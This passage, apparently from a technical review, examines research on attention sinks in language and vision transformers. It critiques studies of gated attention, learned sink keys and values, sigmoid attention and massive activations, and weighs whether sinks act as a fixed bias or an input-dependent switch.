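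Yoo and colleagues found no such pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni. Removing a head with an average sink weight of 0.76 raised accuracy on an audio-visual test by 1.4%, but removing one with an average of 0.78 lowered it by 3.9%. They conclude that sink values do more than absorb attention. The experiment doesn't establish this, because removing a head also removes the information it takes from ordinary tokens. A head with an average sink weight of 0.78 could still attend entirely to ordinary tokens at one position in five.

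### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues explain why inactive heads would help a model. Attention mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' hidden states can become too similar to tell apart. They call this over-mixing. A sink slows the mixing by drawing attention away from the other tokens.

The effect follows from the gate equation. Suppose that the value vector of token $j$ changes by $\delta$ while the attention weights stay the same. The output at position $t$ then changes by

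$$(1-\alpha_t)\,\tilde p_{t,j}\,\delta$$

If $\tilde p_{t,j}$ is 0.2, the output changes by $0.2\delta$ without a sink, but by only $0.02\delta$ when the sink receives 0.9 of the attention weight. The difference compounds over layers because each layer spreads the changes it receives. When Barbero and colleagues perturbed the input of Gemma 7B, the perturbation spread less with the sink than without it. They expect deeper models to need more inactive heads, because more layers mean more mixing.

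This account requires a large $\alpha_t$ but is less specific about the sink's value. It fits both a zero vector (the switch reading) and a constant one (the fixed-bias reading), since neither spreads the sink's own content. It is harder to reconcile with a value that depends on the text.

### Sinks that mark tokens

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, point out that neither a fixed bias nor a switch explains why a text can have several sinks, some at positions that depend on the text. They propose a "catch, tag, release" mechanism. A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and its value vector adds the same tag to each of them. The tokens carry the tag through the residual stream, where later layers can use it to distinguish the group from other tokens.

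Zhang and colleagues' main example is one prompt in Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model. In one head of layer 3, earlier tokens attend to one sink and later tokens attend to a second. They reduced the head's outputs to their main directions of variation and found two clusters, one for each sink. They found similar clusters in layer 17.

The clusters in layer 3 follow almost directly from the attention equation. If each token gives nearly all its weight to one of two sinks, its output is close to that sink's value, so the outputs form two groups whenever the two values differ. The clusters in layer 17 are more interesting, but the tag may not have caused them, since other heads can also distinguish the beginning of a text from its end. Nor do the clusters show that the model uses the tag. Removing the tag in layer 3 and checking whether the later clusters disappear would be a better test.

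To show how a model could use tags, Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that averages the numbers after a separator. It represents each number $x$ as $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -S)$, where $S$ is large. In the first layer, every number after the separator attends almost entirely to it. The value matrix turns the separator into $(0, S)$, which the head adds to the vector of each of those numbers.

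Suppose the sequence is 0.2, 0.4, separator, 0.3, 0.5, with $S = 10$. After the first layer, the second coordinate is about 9 for the last two numbers and 0 for everything before them. The second layer compares these coordinates, gives a weight of about one half to each of the last two numbers, and returns 0.4.

The sink's value in this construction is $(0, S)$ in every sequence. It carries no content from the text, but the contribution still shows which tokens come after the separator, because only those tokens receive it. So a carrier doesn't need a sink value that changes between texts. Zhang and colleagues write that tasks like averaging require the mechanism, but the theorem shows only that these parameters solve the task, and other solutions may work without a sink.

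They also tested the mechanism by compressing Phi-3 Medium to half its parameters. One compression method, OATS, keeps a part of each weight matrix that they link to sinks. Two others, Wanda and SparseGPT, don't keep that part, and they lose some of the sinks. All three compressed models scored similarly on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt. With up to five examples, the OATS model scored highest, and the SparseGPT model didn't improve at all. Tags that separate one example from the next could explain this. But the methods differ in many other ways, and a model can lose its ability to learn from examples for reasons unrelated to sinks.

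Zhang and colleagues expect the other readings to hold for the first token and tagging to describe later sinks. The conference version, *Attention Sinks*, accordingly describes punctuation sinks as dependent on the prompt and the first-token sink as independent of it.

Some sinks appear very late in a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports sinks at tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of a math solution written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-14B. These tokens behaved like ordinary ones up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Tokens before position 1,120 can't attend to any of them, so the sinks' contribution can't be constant over the whole text. The sinks usually fall on words with little meaning, though they might mark stages of the solution. Their positions alone don't show what their value vectors contain.

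### A global signal in audio-visual models

Yoo and colleagues, who apply the token split to Qwen2.5-Omni, regard the sink's value as a global signal that organizes the representations of all tokens. That signal could be a constant or a summary of the input, and their experiments suggest it is a constant.

In one experiment, Yoo and colleagues relaxed the causal mask for the sink so that it could take in information from the whole input. The sink's head outputs stayed nearly identical, with small differences only in the last layer, as expected if massive activations outweigh everything else in the sink's hidden state. Accuracy rose by 0.09 to 0.25 percentage points on two tests in each of two models. They take this as evidence that small refinements of the bias help, but gains this small are weak support for any claim about what the sink carries.

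In another experiment, they rotated the outputs of heads at other positions towards the sink's value vector. They projected each output onto that vector, added the projection to the output, and rescaled the result to the output's original length. Accuracy on three audio-visual tasks rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. This turns an output towards the sink only if the output already points partly that way. For an output such as (1.30, 0.30) and a sink value of (−0.4, 0.6), the projection is negative, so the output turns away. The finished method, OutRo, uses a gate to control the rotation. It improved results on seven video question-answering benchmarks.

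The rotation also reduced attention to the sink. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attending to the sink is unnecessary once tokens have its direction. If so, the direction is useful, which fits the fixed-bias reading better than the reading of the sink as a switch with a zero value. But rotating the outputs also changes the queries and keys in later layers, which could lower the sink's attention weight even if the direction isn't useful.

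### Sinks as hallucination signals

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* shows that sink behaviour differs systematically between texts. Its method, SinkProbe, records the average attention weight that each token receives from later tokens. It feeds the largest averages from every head into a simple classifier trained to separate false answers from correct ones. SinkProbe outperformed other attention-based detectors in most tests across four language models and seven sets of questions.

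This would be impossible if the weights were the same in every text, because the classifier would receive the same numbers each time. But the variation doesn't have to come from the first token. The token with the highest average was almost always in the prompt, usually the start marker. Tokens ranked third or lower were more often in the model's answer, especially for mathematics problems, and these later sinks were important for detection.

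The results are therefore compatible with a fixed bias from the first token and changing contributions from later tokens. They don't show that a sink carries information about whether an answer is true, because the classifier receives only attention weights, which can also reflect the answer's length or type. The researchers make no causal claim, and testing one would require changing the sinks' weights or values and checking whether the model makes more mistakes.

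### Measuring both kinds of variation

The same head can look like a fixed bias or an input-dependent switch, depending on whether one plots the concentrated part of its output or the gate, which is the total weight on the other tokens. If the head's weight on the sink falls from 0.98 to 0.90, the concentrated part shrinks by only 8%, but the gate grows fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10. Both descriptions are right, because the head's output can be written as the constant $v_s$ plus a gated term.

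Separating the readings requires two measurements, namely how much the weight varies across positions and how much the sink's value varies across texts. Write $\alpha_{x,t}$ for the weight at position $t$ of text $x$, $v_x$ for the sink's value in that text, and $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar v$ for their averages. The sink's contribution is then

$$\alpha_{x,t}\,v_x = \bar\alpha\,\bar v + (\alpha_{x,t}-\bar\alpha)\,\bar v + \bar\alpha\,(v_x-\bar v) + (\alpha_{x,t}-\bar\alpha)(v_x-\bar v)$$

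The first term is a true bias. The second is a fixed direction whose strength depends on the position, and the third changes with the text but is the same at every position within it. The last is large only if both the weight and the value vary. To compare them, divide the typical deviation of each factor by its average:

$$D_\alpha = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}\,(\alpha_{x,t}-\bar\alpha)^2}}{\bar\alpha}, \qquad D_v = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}\,\|v_x-\bar v\|^2}}{\|\bar v\|}$$

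| $D_\alpha$ | $D_v$ | Length of the sink's value | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Not negligible | Fixed bias |
| Large | Any | Negligible | Switch |
| Large | Small | Not negligible | Fixed vector that can mark some tokens |
| Small | Large | Not negligible | Carrier of content from the text |

The third row doesn't distinguish a tag from a by-product of switching. If a head attends less to its sink whenever it attends to other tokens, the sink's contribution changes whether or not later layers use that change. Replacing only the sink's contribution with its average, while leaving the gate as it is, would show whether later layers use it. In a text with several sinks, each sink needs its own measurements.

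None of these studies reports both $D_v$ and $D_\alpha$ for the same heads, but separate results for LLaMA2-7B suggest an answer. Templates can replace the model's sink values in every text with almost no loss, so any variation that $D_v$ measures there matters little. The head that responds to code shows that $D_\alpha$ can be large. Its sink value is practically fixed, but how much of that value reaches the output depends on the text.

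## Does a model given an explicit bias stop building an implicit one?

If the concentrated part stands in for a parameter that the architecture lacks, a model that has the parameter shouldn't need to build that part out of tokens. Researchers can test this by adding the parameter before training and looking for sinks and massive activations afterwards. Sun and colleagues did this with a small GPT-2, and the massive activations disappeared. But later experiments got the same result with parameters that add no vector. The standard architecture therefore seems to lack mainly a way for a head to output less, and only secondarily, if at all, a constant vector.

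### An extra key and value in every head

Sun and colleagues gave each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$. These are parameters that belong to no token, and every position can attend to them as if they were one more token. Softmax treats this extra slot like any other, so position $t$ gives it the weight

$$\beta_t = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}}{e^{q_t \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}} + \sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{t,i}}}$$

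and the head's output becomes

$$o_t = \beta_t\, v' + (1-\beta_t)\sum_{i \le t} \tilde p_{t,i}\, v_i$$

where $\tilde p_{t,i}$ are the weights the head would have without the slot. Sun and colleagues call this an explicit attention bias. Like an ordinary sink, though, the slot adds a vector with a fixed direction and a varying strength, and it also scales down what the head takes from the text. An experiment with this slot can't tell which of the two effects the model needed.

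They trained three GPT-2 models for 50,000 steps each, or about 2 billion tokens. One was standard, one had a learned sink token in front of every training sequence, and one had the extra slot. All three scored 3.04 on held-out text. The paper calls this perplexity, but for a model of this kind it is almost certainly the average loss, which would make the perplexity about 21.

The standard model and the one with a sink token both developed massive activations. In the model with the slot, the largest activations grew only gradually from layer to layer. Most of its attention weight still went to the slot, even in the first layer, when averaged over 50 sentences of 30 tokens. Su and colleagues say in their survey that this design eliminates sinks, which is true only if a sink has to be a token.

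The model with the sink token is a useful comparison because that token is the same in every text and so could already supply a fixed key and value. But it passes through the layers as an ordinary hidden state, and each head has to compute its key and value from that state. The model apparently still used massive activations to make the key and value distinctive. Image models with registers behave similarly. In the largest DINOv2 model with four registers, massive activations appear in only one of the registers, so the extra tokens changed where the activations occur without making them unnecessary.

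### Three variants that failed

Sun and colleagues also tried three other changes to GPT-2, and massive activations remained in all of them.

One variant simply adds a learned vector to the head's output:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} p_{t,i}\, v_i + v'$$

This design failed even though it comes closest to the bias that the concentrated part supposedly imitates. It should have worked if the model lacked only a constant vector. The failure is unsurprising because adding $v'$ to the output is equivalent to a value bias, and OpenAI's original GPT-2 has such a bias in every head but still develops sinks and massive activations.

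Another variant adds one entry to every query and key, learned separately for each position. This can raise the first token's score at every later position, whatever the first word is. The head would then have a dependable sink, but the sink's value vector would still come from the first word. The massive activations may have stayed because they keep the word's own content out of that vector, though Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

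The last variant keeps the extra slot but sets both $k'$ and $v'$ to zero. The slot's score is then always 0, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator:

$$p_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{1 + \sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

Evan Miller proposed this formula in 2023 under the name "softmax off by one". A head using it can give the text almost no weight only by pushing every ordinary score far below zero. If 1,000 tokens score 0, the slot gets a weight of about 0.001. Each of those tokens must score about −9.1 for the slot to get a weight of 0.9. With a learned key, the head could leave the ordinary scores at 0 and give the slot a score of 9.1 instead.

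Su and colleagues' survey reports a more favourable result for the same formula, from the study *From Attention to Activation*. The first token's share of attention fell from 65% to 3.3%. The kurtosis of the activations, a measure of how extreme the largest ones are, fell from 1,657 to 3.1, about that of a normal distribution. The survey attributes both changes to the formula. But according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, the study also introduced a new optimizer to reduce extreme activations, which may have caused the drop in kurtosis. If so, the two results are compatible, because a zero slot can draw weight away from the first token and still leave massive activations in place.

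### A learned key with no value

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tests the key and the value separately. The researchers trained Llama-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters on 5 billion tokens. In one version, each head has an extra slot with a learned key and a value vector fixed at zero, so the slot can take attention weight but adds nothing to the output. The table counts heads that give the added slot or the first token an average weight above 0.3.

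| Added to the model | Sink on the addition | Sink on the first token | Massive activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.18% | Yes | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | Yes, on the sink token | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | No | 3.72 |
| Learned key, zero value | 73.34% | 0.00% | No | 3.72 |
| Learned value added to the output | – | 17.53% | Yes | 3.73 |

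The learned key alone has the same effect as the learned key and value together. Learning a value vector as well did not measurably improve the loss, and a value vector without a key changed almost nothing. The survey describes the key design as a matrix added to the existing keys, but that is a different operation, and an ordinary key bias has no effect.

The slot attracts four times as many heads as the first token does in the standard model, probably because the slot never changes. The training sequences often started in the middle of a document, so the first token could be almost any word. When the researchers always put the same token in second position, 69% of heads had a sink there and none had one on the first token.

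Even a very restricted key draws attention. When the key had one learnable entry and zeros elsewhere, 32% of heads had a sink on the slot and 5% still had one on the first token. With 64 learnable entries, the figures were 69% and 0.04%.

These results fit the GPT-2 experiments well. The slot with a zero key and a zero value did not prevent massive activations, but the slot with a learned key and a zero value did, so only the key had to be learnable. Having a place to put attention weight seems to matter more than having an added vector.

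A learned bias $b_K$ shared by all ordinary keys could undermine the comparison. It would add $q_t \cdot b_K/\sqrt{d}$ to every ordinary score but leave the zero slot's score at 0, which gives the same weights as having no bias and a slot whose key is $-b_K$. The zero slot would then act as a learned key, and the two papers would contradict each other. Sun and colleagues used the default settings of NanoGPT, a public reimplementation of GPT-2, which omit such biases. But the two sets of models also differ in size, architecture and training data, and neither paper tested a zero key and a learned key in the same model.

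These models could still get a constant from the component that ordinary value vectors share, so the zero-value result does not prove that they work without one.

### Fixed values of different lengths

The same researchers then gave the slot a fixed, nonzero value vector. They tried two directions, one with a single nonzero entry and one with all entries equal, and three lengths for each.

| Length of the slot's value | Sink on slot, single entry | Sink on first token, single entry | Sink on slot, equal entries | Sink on first token, equal entries |
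|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% | 69.74% | 2.15% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% | 27.99% | 5.93% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% | 0.00% | 11.21% |

As the slot's value vector gets longer, heads shift their attention back to the first token, and massive activations come back. A head that gave 90% of its weight to a slot with a value of length 20 would add a vector of length 18 at that position. The model would then have to remove this vector later or learn an output projection that ignores it. Using the first token avoids this problem because training can make its value as short as necessary.

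The models therefore learn to avoid a long, arbitrary vector. The researchers picked both directions, so this doesn't mean that a learned vector would be useless. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.73 throughout, so the sink's location had little effect on the model's performance.

The same preference appears when all the heads in a layer share one slot. When they shared only the key, 68% had a sink on the slot and 0.2% on the first token. When they also shared a learned value, the figures were 57% and 12%. A value of zero works for every head, but a nonzero value that fits one head's coordinates will usually be wrong for another's.

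### Scaling the output directly

With a zero value, the slot can only act as an implicit gate that scales down what the head reads from the text. If this gating is enough, a model with an explicit scaling factor should need neither the slot nor the sink.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with several versions of attention. One multiplies the attention output by a learned factor that depends on the input. Others add a fixed value vector, or bias terms that vary with the text. Only the scaling factor and Sun and colleagues' slot prevented extreme values from forming. The paper concludes that the slot works by scaling the output, and that the vector it adds is secondary.

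Gated attention applies the same idea in large models. In its simplest form, each head has a learned vector $w$ that produces a gate from the current token's normalized hidden state $x_t$:

$$o_t^{\text{gated}} = \sigma(x_t \cdot w)\, o_t$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the gate between 0 and 1, so the gate can shrink a head's output but can't add anything to it. If sinks existed mainly to add a constant, models with gates should keep them.

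Models given an explicit bias mostly stop building an implicit one. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025), as described in Su and colleagues' survey, compared more than 30 designs in models with 1.7 and 15 billion parameters. Adding a gate after the attention sum reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. Gating also reduced massive activations and the training loss. Alibaba has since used gated attention in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5.

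Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined what the gate has to depend on. They trained models with 7 billion parameters and different gates:

| Gate | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| From the hidden state, one per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| From the hidden state, one per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| From the hidden state, one for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
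| Fixed after training, one per channel | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Fixed after training, one per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| From the position only | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| From the token's embedding only | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

A fixed gate barely reduces the number of sinks, because multiplying a head's output by a constant does nothing that the output projection couldn't already do. To reduce sinks substantially, the gate has to respond to the hidden state, and each head needs its own, because a shared gate can't close one head while leaving another open. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks act as an implicit gate that depends on the input. They say that the two best gates eliminate sinks entirely, but about one head in twenty still has a sink with those gates.

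These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models develop sinks mainly to obtain a constant vector. The few remaining sinks might still supply one. Splitting the outputs of the heads that still have sinks would show whether their concentrated parts are constant and large enough to matter.

### The extra term in gpt-oss

The gpt-oss models from OpenAI use neither a gate nor an extra key. Fu and colleagues give the formula, in which each head has a single learned number $b$ that enters the softmax denominator:

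$$p_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

This is softmax off by one with a learned value in place of the constant 1. According to the survey, MiMo-V2-Flash also has a learned term in the softmax denominator.

The number $b$ is the same for every query, but because it is in the denominator, it gives the head a gate that responds to the text. As with an ordinary sink, the weight left for actual tokens is $\sigma(L_t - b)$, and their pooled score $L_t$ changes with the query and the text. A head with $b = 5$ lets through 12% of its output when $L_t$ is 3 and 88% when it is 7. The fixed gates that failed could not do this, because they multiply the output by the same amount whatever the text.

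The denominator term has no value vector, so it can't supply a constant, but Fu and colleagues still found no first-token sink in the gpt-oss model they plotted. They also compared queries and keys on text samples of 2,000 tokens. In standard models, queries cluster around the first token's key, and the other keys lie far from it. In the gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next models, the first token's key isn't set apart this way, and queries and keys are more spread out. Fu and colleagues argue that this helps a head distinguish relevant tokens in long texts. If so, moving the sink out of the text has a benefit separate from any benefit of removing a constant.

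Many heads still let little through, however. Fu and colleagues measured the average gate of every head in gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Next, and in both models only some heads are consistently open, as in Llama 3.1 8B. An explicit switch therefore changes how the unused heads are kept inactive, but it doesn't make all the heads useful.

### Weights that don't sum to 1

A more radical change is to let each token's weight depend only on its own score. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* replaces softmax with a sigmoid and leaves out the division by the total:

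$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \sigma(s_{t,i})\, v_i$$

A token with a score of −10 gets a weight of about 0.00005, so a head can output almost nothing by scoring every token low, with no leftover weight to assign. In the 60-million-parameter models, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 18.18% to 0.44%, and massive activations disappeared. To apply the usual threshold for a sink, the researchers divided each weight by the total afterwards. When they built this division into the model itself, 30.24% of heads had a sink. The sinks are therefore caused by the requirement that weights sum to 1, not by the shape of the softmax function.

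The result held in models with 1 billion parameters, where sigmoid attention reduced the share from 45.11% to 2.46%. The larger sigmoid model had a slightly worse loss than the softmax model (3.10 against 3.07), although the small sigmoid model's loss had been slightly better (3.70 against 3.73). Fine-tuning both larger models on about 200,000 conversations showed no difference in stability.

Sigmoid attention removes the pressure to form a sink without replacing the sink's vector, and models perform about as well as they do with softmax. At these sizes, the constant a sink provides helps little, if at all.

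### Gates and a global pathway in vision models

Image models complicate this account. Fesser and colleagues trained ViT-L, an image transformer, for 50 epochs with and without a gate after attention. They counted null sinks, whose values are close to zero, and broadcast sinks, which add a substantial shared vector. The gate reduced null sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, as expected from the language results, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The gated model therefore had about eleven times as many sinks in total as the standard one.

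Fesser and colleagues suggest that once a model has an explicit way to switch heads off, it shifts shared computation towards broadcast sinks. Since such sinks added nearly the same vector for every image in DINOv2, gating might even encourage implicit biases. But a simpler explanation may be that a gated head doesn't need to keep its sink's value short, because it can close the gate instead. If the count used values from before the gate, some of the new broadcast sinks could be null sinks whose contribution the gate blocks. Measuring the contributions after the gate would settle this.

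Fesser and colleagues also added a global pathway, which gives the model a way to share information without attention. In each layer, the pathway forms a weighted average of all tokens and adds it to every token through a gate. To encourage the model to use it, they penalized the part of the attention update that all tokens have in common. For a single image, the penalized quantity is

$$\frac{n\,\|\bar a\|^2}{\sum_t \|a_t\|^2}$$

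where $a_t$ is the attention block's contribution to token $t$, $\bar a$ is its mean over the image's $n$ tokens, and a tiny constant in the denominator is left out. This equals $1 - R$ for the whole attention update, with $R$ as the share of variance left after subtracting the mean. The penalty therefore discourages attention from adding any constant within an image, whether from a sink or from other tokens.

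The table shows the number of broadcast sinks, the accuracy on ImageNet, and scores on two tests of labelling image regions, ADE20K and Pascal VOC:

| Model | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet | ADE20K | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Pathway with penalty | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate and pathway with penalty | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

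Without a gate, the pathway and penalty made the model clearly worse on all three tests. Perhaps the model needed the shared part of its attention output and the pathway was a poor substitute, or perhaps the penalty disrupted training. With a gate added, the model did about as well as the standard one or slightly better. The number of sinks is therefore a poor guide to a model's quality.

A smaller experiment tests more directly whether an explicit alternative replaces an implicit one. Fesser and colleagues added the pathway to a two-layer model that has to copy one token's content to every position. Without the penalty, the model kept using a sink instead of the pathway, and the sink's average attention weight in the second layer was 0.91. When the penalty was added, the pathway carried the content, no token received an average weight above 0.06, and the error hardly changed.

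A model can therefore keep an implicit solution even when it has an explicit one that works equally well. This weakens one argument against the bias interpretation, which is that massive activations remained when Sun and colleagues added $v'$ to the output. GPT-2 may not have needed a constant, or it may have kept getting one from its sinks because moving it to $v'$ brought no benefit.

### From retrained models to LLaMA2-7B

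All of these experiments compare models trained in different ways. They show which components a model can be trained without, but a trained model may still depend on a component that another model never develops. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that removing the learned sink token, or the learned key and value, from a trained model made it much worse, although a model trained without either reaches almost the same loss. During training, later blocks adapt to whatever earlier blocks supply.

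The same could be true of the constant in LLaMA2-7B. Gated models show that a language model can work well without a strong sink, but only interventions on LLaMA2-7B can show whether it would work without the vector its sinks add. Massive activations disappear from a GPT-2 with a learned key and value, but this doesn't prove that LLaMA2-7B uses its sinks as a bias, because a gate that adds nothing also makes them disappear.

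None of these studies reports how long the learned value vector $v'$ becomes or how much its weight $\beta_t$ varies between positions. If $v'$ shrinks towards zero during training, the model uses only the scaling. If $v'$ stays long and $\beta_t$ is steady, the model has learned to add a constant even though nothing forced it to. The comparison between a learned and a zero value also needs repeating in larger models, since a difference too small to see at 60 million parameters might matter at 7 billion.
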